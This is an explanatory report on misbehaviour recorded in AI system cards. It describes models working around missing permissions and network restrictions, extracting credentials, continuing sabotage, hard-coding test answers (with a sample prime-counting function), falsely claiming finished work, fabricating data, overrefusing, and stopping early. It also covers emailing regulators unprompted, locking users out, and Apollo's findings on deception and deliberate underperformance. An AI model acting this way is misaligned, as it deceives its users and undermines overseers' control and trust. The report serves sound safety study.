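Anthropic interprets these incidents as the models trying too hard to help the user. In the pilot use of Sonnet 4.6, it saw no concerning action taken for any reason other than to complete the task. For Mythos Preview, after what it called substantial investigation, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was using unwanted means to solve the user's problem, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. Anthropic did not believe that any version of the model it had tested would try to undermine Anthropic's safeguards more generally.

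There is decent evidence that Mythos Preview took these actions to finish its assigned task and not to pursue a hidden goal. During training, it tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. In every instance that Anthropic observed, it used the access only for the assigned task. The attempts that monitors detected in staff use were never subtle and often failed. A model with something to hide would probably be more careful, though monitors may have missed subtler attempts.

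An outside tester looked for hidden goals more directly by casting Mythos Preview as a research assistant at an AI laboratory. The model never set out to compromise AI safety research. But when the tester gave it partly finished work that already contained small acts of sabotage, an early version continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later version in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. In 65 percent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its stated reasoning did not match its actions. The tester warned that the models could probably recognize these scenarios as tests, and doubted that the situation would arise in real use, since a model would first have to begin the sabotage. Even so, the result suggests that a model can continue sabotage already under way without having a goal of its own.

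A model that means well can still become more dangerous as it improves. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the expert for harder climbs. The model acted recklessly at a lower rate than Opus 4.6, but employees gave it more freedom and watched it less, and it was better at getting past obstacles. Anthropic attributes the rise in incidents mostly to this wider use, though elsewhere in the card it partly blames slightly worse behavior in the early versions.

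One criticism of the cards is that they describe overeager actions without explaining why the model didn't stop and ask. This is largely fair for two of the models. The Opus 4.6 card has case studies on several odd behaviors, including unexpected changes of language, but none on overeager actions. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic left out studies of the model's internals altogether because it did not consider them urgent for a model less capable than Opus 4.6.

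It is less fair to the Mythos Preview card, for which Anthropic examined the internal activity of early versions of the model as they took overeager or destructive actions. One tool broke this activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear along with a recognizable concept such as a security risk. Another turned the activity into short English descriptions, though Anthropic cautions that these may contain invented details. Anthropic also strengthened or weakened particular patterns to see whether the model's behavior changed, a technique known as steering.

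In one session that Anthropic's researchers examined, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and correctly reported this. The user answered, "But you did it before!" The model then searched more and more aggressively for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the running program that supervised it. While it did so, features linked to security risks, unsafe code, and persisting after failure were active. The researchers speculate that the drive to complete the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk. The user's reply probably mattered too, because it could easily be read as an instruction to try harder.

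In many of these cases, there were signs that the models internally represented a step as risky or against the rules, so their behavior can't be explained simply by a failure to notice. But a model could notice a rule without accepting that it applied. In the case where the model disguised a blocked request, features for evasion and policy violations were active, although the English descriptions suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate.

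When researchers steered the model by strengthening patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed, it deliberated less and took more destructive actions. Strengthening patterns for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did strengthening those for being cautious, analytical or a perfectionist. Anthropic suggests that the positive patterns push the model to act immediately, while the negative ones make it stop and think, which tends to draw its attention to an action's risks. In sessions without steering, the positive patterns were stronger just before destructive actions than before pauses for thought, which is consistent with this explanation.

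These experiments help explain when a model goes ahead. To study where the habit came from, Anthropic took records of misaligned actions, cut them off shortly before the action, and compared how the finished model and the base model, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, continued them. Overeagerness and cheating on tasks had increased most during the later training, while destructive actions and deception had declined modestly. Anthropic warns that it's hard to know how a base model would naturally behave in this sort of work, and that the records themselves may have made it more likely to misbehave.

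In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples in which closely related behavior was specifically rewarded. No other finding in these cards comes as close to identifying a cause. The search results are also consistent with a training episode that Anthropic describes, in which the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug. The model emptied the files instead, which counted as a valid solution. A feature associated with guilt over wrongdoing was active as the model considered emptying them. Anthropic is concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach a model to ignore restrictions in general, even ones it represents internally as morally binding.

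If that is right, a laboratory can accidentally produce overeager models by training them on slightly broken tasks that reward working around the fault. This would also explain why the behavior appears when employees forget to grant a permission or a service goes down, since those situations resemble a broken training task. It could explain some of the concealment too. In a small number of training episodes, Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, and in one of them about how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. A model that has learned to satisfy graders might hide a shortcut from a user for the same reason, with no further goal.

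Anthropic has not shown that this explains most of the incidents. It does not report how much of the training data rewarded such behavior, and it could not trace the overall change to particular patterns inside the model. It adjusted the training several times with these incidents in mind and credits those adjustments with much of the improvement in the final version, but its account of the incidents does not describe the adjustments. Publishing each adjustment and how far overeager behavior fell after it would test the explanation fairly directly.

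## Code written to pass tests

An overeager action often does damage that somebody notices, such as a lost change or a stopped process. Special-casing leaves the user with what looks like finished work. This Python function, for example, should count the prime numbers up to any number `n`:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n == 10:
        return 4
    if n == 100:
        return 25
    if n == 1000:
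        return 168
    return 0
```

If the tests check only 10, 100 and 1,000, the function passes all of them because its code contains those three answers. It can't count primes, so for 20 it returns 0 instead of 8.

Anthropic traced the special-casing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and the behavior that earns high scores is strengthened. If the score for a programming task depends only on passing the tests, the function above scores as high as a real prime counter. Special-casing improves the model's score only when it can't solve the problem, so it learns to special-case when it is stuck.

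### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet case

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as this explanation predicts. Anthropic found that in Claude Code and similar tools, the model typically first tried several times to write a general solution, running the tests and debugging after each failure. It sometimes added special cases for the tests that still failed, but only after repeated failures. Most often it returned the expected values directly, but it also changed tests to match its code's output. This tended to happen when the model couldn't find a complete solution, when the tests contradicted each other, or when unusual inputs didn't fit a general approach.

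User testing missed the behavior because it was rare in normal use. Anthropic found it in training transcripts using automated classifiers, which are AI systems that sort text into categories. Training was a good place to look because it probably contains far more repeated failed attempts at hard problems than a few weeks of ordinary use.

Users have little reason to report code that passes its tests. Programmers rely on tests to decide whether work is finished, partly so that they don't have to read every line. They may therefore miss special cases, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet often labeled them in comments where a careful reader could have found them. Any fault then appears only when the program receives an input that no test covered, perhaps weeks later and to somebody else. By then it looks like an ordinary bug, and the person who finds it may not know that a model wrote the code.

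Classifiers can also miss the behavior if they are run on the wrong prompts, even when the sample is large and varied. Anthropic first discovered some of the reward hacking by monitoring the model's written reasoning. When it applied similar monitoring to 9,833 varied prompts, it did not find the behavior. This fits the claim that special-casing was rare outside difficult programming work.

The model's reasoning is also an incomplete record. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with and without a clue pointing to one answer. When the clue changed the model's choice to that answer, Anthropic checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the clue. For a clue that amounted to reward hacking, the rate of mentions was zero on both sets of questions. Monitoring that depends on a model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed these cases, so it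 helps to examine the code and the changes to test files too.

Special-casing did not always improve the model's score. In one evaluation for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the model had to speed up a program for training AI systems. It made the program seven times as fast with all the tests passing, but further changes broke some of them. It then wrote the expected values for the failing tests into the code and submitted a slower program than the earlier working version. This looks more like a habitual response to failing tests than a calculated attempt to get the best score.

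Anthropic described its pre-launch mitigations as partial. Changes to training had significantly reduced special-casing in typical use, and developers who still had trouble could instruct the model to write general solutions. The company also suggested watching for long cycles of editing and testing a single file, comments that mention particular tests, and unexpected changes to test files, all of which a monitor can detect even when every test passes.

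Users still ran into the remaining cases. One wrote online that the model, in Claude Code, kept hard-coding a function's output for 1, 2 and 3 because this passed the tests, and that several new attempts went no better. One complaint can't show how common the problem was, but Anthropic acknowledged in its next system card that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to do this, particularly in Claude Code, and that the tendency was much stronger than in the previous Sonnet model.

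### Hidden tests and impossible tasks

While training Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic built evaluations for reward hacking and ran them throughout to detect it early. None of these evaluations depended on a user noticing that something was wrong.

The first evaluation used difficult coding problems from training on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had shown some tendency to cheat. Anthropic first confirmed that each problem had a reasonable honest solution. It then scored the models' answers by using a classifier to detect signs of cheating and by running the code against hidden tests that the models had never seen. For example, the function at the start of this section would fail a hidden test for the number of primes up to 20.

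The second evaluation used impossible tasks. Anthropic wrote requests like those of real users but built a fault into each, such as a bug in a test or a missing piece of software, and didn't tell the model. The model worked in a sandbox, and the researchers accepted every action it took. No honest solution could succeed, so the right response was to report the problem. Cheating is easier to identify on these tasks than on ordinary ones, where honest and dishonest code may both pass. The researchers also repeated the tasks with an added instruction to write a general solution, report faulty tests and not hard-code anything.

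In one of these tasks, the model had to write a function to calculate integrals. The last of four tests expected a value of about 0.15, but the correct answer is about 0.84. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct function, could not determine why the last test failed, and hard-coded the expected answers to all four tests. It told the user that everything passed and listed the special cases among the features of its solution. With the added instruction, it still wrote a special case for the faulty test.

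Opus 4 also forced the faulty test to pass when it had no such instruction, but it told the user that the expected value appeared to be wrong. With the instruction, it kept its correct function and reported the faulty test. The improved honesty is useful even when the code is no better, because a user who knows about a special case can remove it.

Anthropic also tracked reward hacking in two of its training environments. The results below are the corrected ones, and lower rates are better.

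| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected coding problems, classifier | 44% | 4% | 9% |
| Selected coding problems, hidden tests | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Impossible tasks, no added instruction | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hard-code | 80% | 7% | 19% |
| First training environment | 54% | 13% | 15% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

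The newer models did better on every measure, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic chose the coding problems because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cheated on them, which puts that model at a disadvantage. On those problems, cheating fell by 80 percent or more according to the classifier, but by a little less than half according to the hidden tests. Anthropic had developed its classifiers partly around the hard-coding it saw in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they may detect hard-coding better than newer forms of cheating. But code can also fail a hidden test because of an ordinary mistake rather than cheating.

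The instruction did not lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, which was 78 percent without it and 80 percent with it. Three months earlier, Anthropic had recommended a similar instruction to developers and reported that such measures could reduce special-casing further. Both findings could be true, since impossible tasks are an extreme case. But a developer who followed the advice would have had less protection than it implied, especially when a test was broken.

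Anthropic originally reported that, when told not to hard-code, Opus 4 cheated on 5 percent of the impossible tasks and Sonnet 4 on 10 percent. After finding an error, it published the correct figures in August 2025, 19 percent for Opus 4 and 7 percent for Sonnet 4, and updated the original card in September. The caption below the results still describes a ninefold reduction for Opus 4 and a 4.5-fold reduction for Sonnet 4. The corrected rates give reductions of just under threefold for Opus 4 and about sevenfold for Sonnet 4, which reverses the caption's conclusion that Opus 4 may respond better to instructions than Sonnet 4.

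The card's summary may have the same problem. It gives an average decrease in hard-coding, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of 67 percent for Opus 4 and 69 percent for Sonnet 4. Averaging the corrected rates gives decreases of 61 percent for Opus 4 and 69 percent for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic credits the improvement to several changes. It expanded its monitoring of training, trained human reviewers to recognize reward hacks, made its coding environments harder to exploit, and made the instructions in those environments match the scoring more closely. The last change addresses a cause of the problem, because a model asked for a general solution but scored only on passing tests has an incentive to ignore the request.

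Impossible tasks were still in use in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists a hacking rate of 37.5 percent for that model on impossible coding problems, compared with 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. With an instruction not to cheat, the rates were 20 and 37.5 percent. All four figures would fit a test of only 40 attempts, and if that was the size, the models differed by just three attempts without the instruction. The instruction lowered the rate more for Mythos Preview, which is consistent with the earlier finding that Opus 4.6 often kept improvising when told not to.

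The same difference appeared in impossible tasks that required the models to operate graphical programs. According to *Reward Hacking*, Mythos Preview cheated in 13.3 percent of cases with a neutral prompt and 3.8 percent when instructed not to. Opus 4.6 cheated in 24 percent of cases with the neutral prompt and 31.6 percent with the instruction. The increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped.

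The coding results, from 51 percent for Opus 4 in 2025 to 37.5 percent for Mythos Preview, are not reliable evidence of a steady trend, because the later problems may have been harder or easier. Judging by their contents lists, the cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 have no section on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic instead included a section on reward hacking and lying in training environments in its review of Mythos 5.1's training data. Training reviews can find kinds of cheating that nobody thought to test for, but they are less useful for comparing models because the models' training tasks may differ.

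### Later variants

Special-casing is one of several ways a model can pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. Staff noticed some of the later forms, but others appeared only in training records.

| Behavior | Model | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about code output | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Deliberate testing by staff |
| Overriding tests, or detecting which test is running | Claude Opus 4 | Investigation during training |
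| Claiming to have tested work when it had not | Claude Mythos 5 | Examples of the model's shortcomings as a researcher |
| Confident claims resting on invented data | Claude Opus 5 | Internal and external pilot users |
| Editing or deleting tests | Claude Opus 5 | Automated review of training |
| Guessing credentials for reward | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Review of training |

A company-wide exercise before the release of Opus 4 turned up false statements about code output, which Anthropic classed as related to reward hacking. People can catch these statements fairly easily by running the code and comparing the result with what the model claimed. Running the tests does not reveal special-casing, because the code passes them, as the model claimed.

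During training, Opus 4 sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests, behavior that few users would ever see. In one case, it couldn't work out why a test expected a size of 10, so it hard-coded that number for that situation. It called this "clearly a hack" and submitted it anyway. In another case, Anthropic found that the model believed a test was wrong and wrote code to check whether that test was running.

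The problem also appeared in mathematics. During training, Anthropic accidentally asked Opus 4 to prove a false statement. The model found a counterexample and considered telling the user, but then gave a plausible-looking proof without mentioning the counterexample. Proof-checking software would have rejected the proof. Where no such software exists, the user would need enough expertise to find the error.

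By June 2026, the examples were more about what a model claimed about its own work. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with human researchers, it listed a case in which the model reported testing something end to end when it had not. In another, the model reported that a production release was healthy without checking sufficiently. It also once tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. These cases appear to come from real work, and an employee or reviewer could check each claim against what had happened.

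Pilot users of Opus 5 complained about a similar problem, overconfident claims, which Anthropic lists among the main themes of internal feedback. Some of those claims rested on data the model had fabricated, and theatrical retractions often followed. Outside users reported much the same and also said the model sometimes did less than they had asked. Neither group's main complaints included edited or deleted tests.

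In its review of Opus 5's training, Anthropic reports some instances of the model editing or deleting tests in order to pass, but doesn't give a rate. It also found cases in which the model invented the output of code it had never run, or tried to meet what it guessed were the grading criteria instead of doing the task. For the review, an automated system read summaries of about one and a half million episodes from the final phase of training, Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

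The difference between the two sources does not prove that Opus 5 never interfered with tests during staff use. A pilot user is more likely to notice an invented number or an embarrassing retraction than a missing test. The model may also have cheated less often outside training. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. If Opus 5 was similar, its pilot users would have seen less of this behavior however carefully they looked.

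Monitoring of internal traffic caught Opus 5 covering up a mismatch in an evaluation. The model calculated 3,300 as the answer to a multiple-choice question, found that this wasn't an option, and tried to guess the answer key. It then left out a figure that would have exposed the inconsistency and presented its guess as the result of a calculation. Someone who saw only the final answer would have had to redo the arithmetic to notice. Anthropic saw misleading answers at least as serious as this in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

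More recent cards focus more on whether a model admits to its shortcuts. Anthropic's automated behavioral audit now scores false claims that a task is complete and failures to disclose bad or lazy work. Opus 5 improved substantially on disclosure, and Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Special-casing was hard for users to notice because the model reported success, and the audit tests for this kind of misreporting, though only in simulation.

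Some of the computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. Anthropic also found related reward hacking in environments it had kept out of training, so the model had learned something broader than how to exploit a few faulty tasks. Anthropic audited every computer-use environment in the training mix and removed the affected ones from future runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on them.

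## Refusals and unrequested initiative

Employees also report milder faults. The model may refuse a legitimate task, which Anthropic calls overrefusal, stop a task before it needs to, or do more than the user asked. In all three cases it stays within its permissions, unlike the models that used other people's credentials to get past an obstacle, and it doesn't present unfinished work as done. These faults mostly waste employees' time, and Anthropic says little about them.

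### Refusals in pilot use

Anthropic devotes only a line or two to refusals in its accounts of pilot use. The complaints below come from people trying the models before release, not from tests.

| Model | Complaint | Setting | Who complained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, mainly earlier versions | Scattered overrefusals | Research tasks | Employees |
| Claude Opus 4.8, snapshots | Occasional overrefusals; bad tone when refusing | Not stated | Employees and outside users, reported together |
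| Claude Sonnet 5, especially earlier snapshots | Overrefusal and preachiness | Worse with extended thinking off | Employees; outside users agreed about overrefusal |
| Claude Sonnet 5, snapshots | Too quick to suspect an attack | Not stated | Employees |

None of these accounts includes the text of a refused request, so readers have to take it on trust that the refusals were mistaken.

The research tasks that Mythos Preview declined may have been AI safety research. Anthropic compares these refusals to those of earlier models, some of which it had already found to be hesitant to help with legitimate safety work. Such work can look like misuse because it may involve studying how a model deceives its monitors or how someone could break its safeguards.

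Anthropic tests for this with simulated coding requests in which the user explains their background and the larger project. With extended thinking on (a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering), Mythos Preview refused 18 percent of these requests and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 12 percent. Most refusals were partial, with the model discussing the project seriously and offering to write the parts it considered safe. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 later had the lowest refusal rate of any recent model on this kind of request.

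The ranking is reversed for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Anthropic's May 2025 example about the correct way to store ammunition at home. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview refused 0.06 percent of these questions and Opus 4.6 refused 0.71 percent. Mythos Preview refused about 1.5 times as often as Opus 4.6 on the other set of prompts, but most employee requests resemble neither set.

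The most detailed complaints concern Sonnet 5, which employees said refused too much and sounded preachy. Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which uses simulated conversations, supports the complaint about tone. In the audit, Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses (ones that discourage, dismiss or lecture the user) than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though it refused harmless requests about as often.

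Employees also found Sonnet 5 oversensitive to suspected prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to make a model act against its user's wishes. This may be a side effect of a real improvement, though Anthropic does not make that connection. In Anthropic's tests of browser use with extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, such attacks succeeded 0.93 percent of the time against Sonnet 5 and 50.7 percent against Sonnet 4.6. But the tests count only successful attacks, so a model that distrusted every web page would get a perfect score. Employees notice the false alarms because they interrupt real work.

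### Why staff report few refusals

One likely reason for the small number of reports is that models mostly learn to refuse requests about subjects such as weapons, self-harm and fraud, which seldom come up when an engineer is fixing a bug. Even when Anthropic asked employees to explore Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 broadly, its summary of their concerns included mildly harmful answers but not refusals. Security work is an exception. In tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. An employee who tests software for weaknesses could run into such refusals often, even if colleagues who write ordinary code never do.

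Employees may also work under different safeguards than customers do. A customer's request can fail because the model declines it or because a separate classifier blocks it. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers among its protections against biological and chemical misuse, along with controls on who can get an exemption. Anthropic does not say in its account of pilot use whether employees worked with the classifiers on. If they had exemptions, they would have learned little about the blocks customers encounter.

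An employee whose request is refused can also reword it or give it to an older model, and will probably try that before reporting the refusal. All this makes staff reports a poor measure of how often a model refuses, though they can still reveal kinds of refusal that the prepared prompts don't cover.

### Stopping early

According to Anthropic, pilot users complained that Opus 4.8 often stopped early and paused to ask unnecessary questions during interactive agentic work. In the same setting, it also gave users the odd advice to go to bed.

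The hesitation may be a side effect of greater caution. Opus 4.8 took reckless actions much less often than Claude Opus 4.7, and asking the user is the right response to many of the obstacles that led other models to overreach. However, Anthropic does not make this connection. The caution was also uneven, as pilot users complained that Opus 4.8 deleted files when it was debatable whether the task required it.

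The same card also describes a stranger form of early stopping. Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the alignment assessment with staff discussions on Slack. Mythos Preview reported that a prominent pattern in those discussions was Opus 4.8 stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation. It also mentioned evidence from Opus 4.8's internals suggesting that the model was aware of taking a shortcut, and recommended connecting this evidence more explicitly with the pilot feedback.

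Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable but still lists only hesitation and early stopping among the pilot complaints. Users can tell a hesitant model to continue, but they may give up or do the work by hand if they believe it has stopped on principle. The evidence is indirect, since it is one model's summary of conversations that outsiders cannot read.

Mythos Preview stopped early mainly in chat. Employees found that it tried to wrap up conversations sooner than they expected, even when it seemed engaged in the subject. After one user pointed this out, the model broke off its reply mid-sentence, then confirmed that it had done so on purpose. Anthropic saw a related pattern in 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, 55 percent of which ended in circular discussion of their inability to conclude. In technical work, the same model tended to keep going when it should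 have waited for a person. Testing how readily it ends a chat would therefore provide little evidence of whether it stops in time during agentic work.

### Claude Opus 4 and unrequested initiative

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Opus 4 took more initiative than earlier models in agentic work. In ordinary coding, when the user asked for one specific change, it tended to clean up the code more broadly unless told not to. Anthropic considered this fairly benign and did not say whether employees or tests had revealed it. The cleanup may well improve the code, but the user then has to review many changes instead of one, and any of them could introduce a bug.

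The more dramatic examples come from simulations. In one, Opus 4 was an information management assistant at a fictional pharmaceutical company, and a simulated user asked it a simple, loosely related question. While looking into it, the model found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from regulators. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to the US Food and Drug Administration and a federal inspector general, copying the financial regulator and a news organization.

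The model had an email tool and a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) directing it to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience even against routine procedures. No user had asked it to contact anyone, but given those instructions, it is hard to say that it exceeded its permissions. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat less extreme actions with subtler prompts. In some scenarios involving serious wrongdoing, the model locked users out of systems.

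None of these emails came from staff use. Anthropic thought reporting fraud this way might be appropriate in principle, but warned that a model could act on incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful about encouraging initiative in situations that might look ethically questionable. That advice fits the evidence, since the scenarios combined apparent wrongdoing, tools for acting on it and, in the clearest case, explicit encouragement. An employee asking for a bug fix would rarely provide all three.

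To compare models, Anthropic ran a classifier on 414 transcripts from its automated behavioral audit. The classifier looked for surprising, high-impact actions that the model took without direct prompting.

| Model | Cases in 414 transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 42 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 58 | 14% |

Opus 4 had the most cases, but Sonnet 4, which came out at the same time, had the fewest, so newer models were not simply taking more initiative than older ones. If each transcript is treated as an independent trial, chance would fairly often produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, but probably not one as large as the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Like other audit results, the counts can be used to compare models but do not show how often users would be surprised. They also do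 not measure severity, and Anthropic found that the Opus 4 cases often involved more extreme measures, such as immediately sending an email.

The milder habit of adding to a task has continued in later models. Anthropic's review of Sonnet 5's training found instances of the model completing tasks or adding features that the user had not requested. Employees who piloted Sonnet 5 complained instead that it followed instructions too literally, including ones that looked irrelevant or accidental. Staff had used the model so little that it could have had both faults.

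### Impressions of Claude Mythos Preview

The "Impressions" section of the Mythos Preview card gives the fullest description of what a model was like to work with. Anthropic added the section as an experiment because it was not releasing the model to the public, so most people could not form their own impressions. The section draws on observations from employees in various roles and presents them as illustrations, not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations.

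Some of the material is also secondhand. Anthropic gave copies of Mythos Preview access to Slack discussions about the model, prompted them to describe its behavior, and summarized the responses. Anthropic warned that the model tends to produce overly neat narratives.

In that summary, Mythos Preview comes across as a colleague with its own opinions. It questioned how researchers had framed an idea, suggested alternatives, and sometimes spotted things they had missed. It was also less likely than earlier models to back down when a user disagreed, which could turn into overconfidence. This kind of initiative is easy to tolerate because a suggestion changes nothing until someone accepts it.

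In software engineering, the model acted more independently. Early testers could give it an objective and a way to check progress, then leave it alone for many hours. One tester found that the model had adapted a program built for another system to assemble the programming tools it needed in an environment that did not support them. Employees who worked with it step by step saw less benefit, and some thought it was too slow.

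The testers were enthusiastic about letting the model work unsupervised, but elsewhere in the card Anthropic advises caution about running it unmonitored where it could do significant harm. The two views are compatible if most long sessions go well and a few go badly wrong.

Mythos Preview also occasionally expanded a task beyond the request, much as Opus 4 had done with its cleanups. It sometimes changed how existing code behaved in subtle ways. Several engineers said that checking the model's work was now the slowest part of the process. The notes it left in code made this harder because they often referred to details that a reader wouldn't have.

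Reliability engineers, who keep live systems running, gave a more mixed account. Mythos Preview found the first signs of a fault very quickly, often before an engineer had opened two dashboards. It also helped a team in London set up a model in an unfamiliar production environment, working through the errors one by one. But it frequently mistook correlation for causation and stuck to its explanation when another was possible. Anthropic concluded that it still could not be left alone to apply even generic fixes in production.

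## Reviews before internal use and pauses during it

Engineers tried Mythos Preview on production systems while Anthropic was still testing it. In that sense, a pilot is already a deployment inside the company, because the model handles real credentials, code and servers while evaluators are still measuring what it can do. Employees had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when its system card came out.

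Staff access can also be broad. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports using the model for research, model training, security and safeguards work, both with and without frequent human involvement. Although the model had no permission to manage access controls, Anthropic concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under assessment, which range from undermining safety research to poisoning the training data of later models. The company could not rule out any of them on the basis of restricted access alone.

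A laboratory has to decide when a snapshot is safe enough for its own staff to use, with less evidence than it has when deciding whether to release a model to customers. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use a snapshot as soon as evaluations run during training suggested it was ready. Employees could then run early snapshots in coding tools, with settings that let an agent act without approval at each step.

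### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research advised against using an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even internally. Apollo, an outside evaluator hired by Anthropic, had used simulations to test the snapshot's willingness and ability to commit sabotage. According to Anthropic's published summary, the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when asked about it. Apollo saw it try to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. It could also underperform on purpose after discovering that a good result would get it withdrawn.

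Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe in this way. The attempts would probably have failed in practice, and the snapshot was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Sonnet models. But it deceived so often when deception served its goal that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic replied that the findings largely matched its own observations but questioned how much they implied about ordinary use. It attributed most of the behavior to a severe fault in that snapshot, which followed harmful system prompts too readily. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Artificial details, such as a company named SocialMedia Co., also made the absolute level of risk uncertain. Anthropic still called the increase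 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly concerning.

This reply is somewhat convincing for internal use, because a company can control many of the system prompts its staff work with. It is less convincing when an employee builds a custom agent and tells it to finish the job whatever happens.

Anthropic later reduced the fault through several rounds of training changes, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but it believed Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other deployed models, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit and on other tests. Repeating Apollo's tests would have been more convincing. Anthropic also does not say in its reply whether employees were already using the snapshot or whether the advice changed who could use it, so outsiders can't tell if the company followed the advice.

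### The review of Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026, Anthropic was worried enough about the capabilities of a new model, Mythos Preview, to add a check. For 24 hours, it kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and other agentic tools and gave access only to a small group of testers. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Specialists in alignment, security and model internals ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, and research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the block.

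Some of the work expanded existing simulated tests. The team ran a larger automated behavioral audit, then a variant that suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The team also checked whether the model was hiding dangerous capabilities and measured how much the model could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or root cryptographic keys, on which a system's other protections depend. The team also gave the model a week of real prompts employees had sent to internal coding agents, and ran the offline monitor on the results.

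The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The snapshot refused to help with either kind of theft, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. However, Anthropic found the snapshot meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it. Its stronger unwritten reasoning also made it more plausible that the model could plan something without leaving a trace in its visible text. The snapshot also misrepresented its own work by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't and, on difficult mathematics, by knowingly submitting incorrect proofs.

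The review recommended proceeding and did not predict the reckless actions that followed. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally. It had seen related reward hacking in training but could not tell how that would carry over to real work. In the end, it judged the risk manageable, but wrote that this kind of surprise "sets a concerning precedent".

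Anthropic attributes the miss mostly to the limits of a short test. The auditor model has trouble simulating very long sessions, where the worst behavior occurred. A small group of testers can't give a model as much varied work as a whole company does, but adding more testers would defeat the purpose of restricting access. The deadline also encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures.

Rare behavior is even harder to catch before internal use. Monitoring later found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. Even if tests perfectly resembled real work, testers would need about 30,000 independent completions for a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior with exactly that rate at least once. At one in a million transcripts, the limit Anthropic gave for clear cover-ups in Claude Code, they would need about three million transcripts. Testers who have one day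 therefore have to provoke rare behavior deliberately, which requires some idea of what triggers it.

Anthropic still thought the exercise was worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. In a retrospective, it concluded that the team should first try its tests on an even earlier snapshot, so that technical problems would not use up the 24 hours. It also planned more evaluations inside the real coding tools.

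It is unclear whether later models had the same review. The Mythos Preview card describes it under its own heading in the introduction to the alignment assessment. In Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1, that introduction has headings for key findings and for Claude's own review of the assessment, but none for a review before internal use. Anthropic may have made the review routine and stopped giving it a heading, or it may have dropped the review.

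### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's case involved a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, they would stop and return to the user, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, OpenAI found that its existing evaluations had missed the resulting failures.

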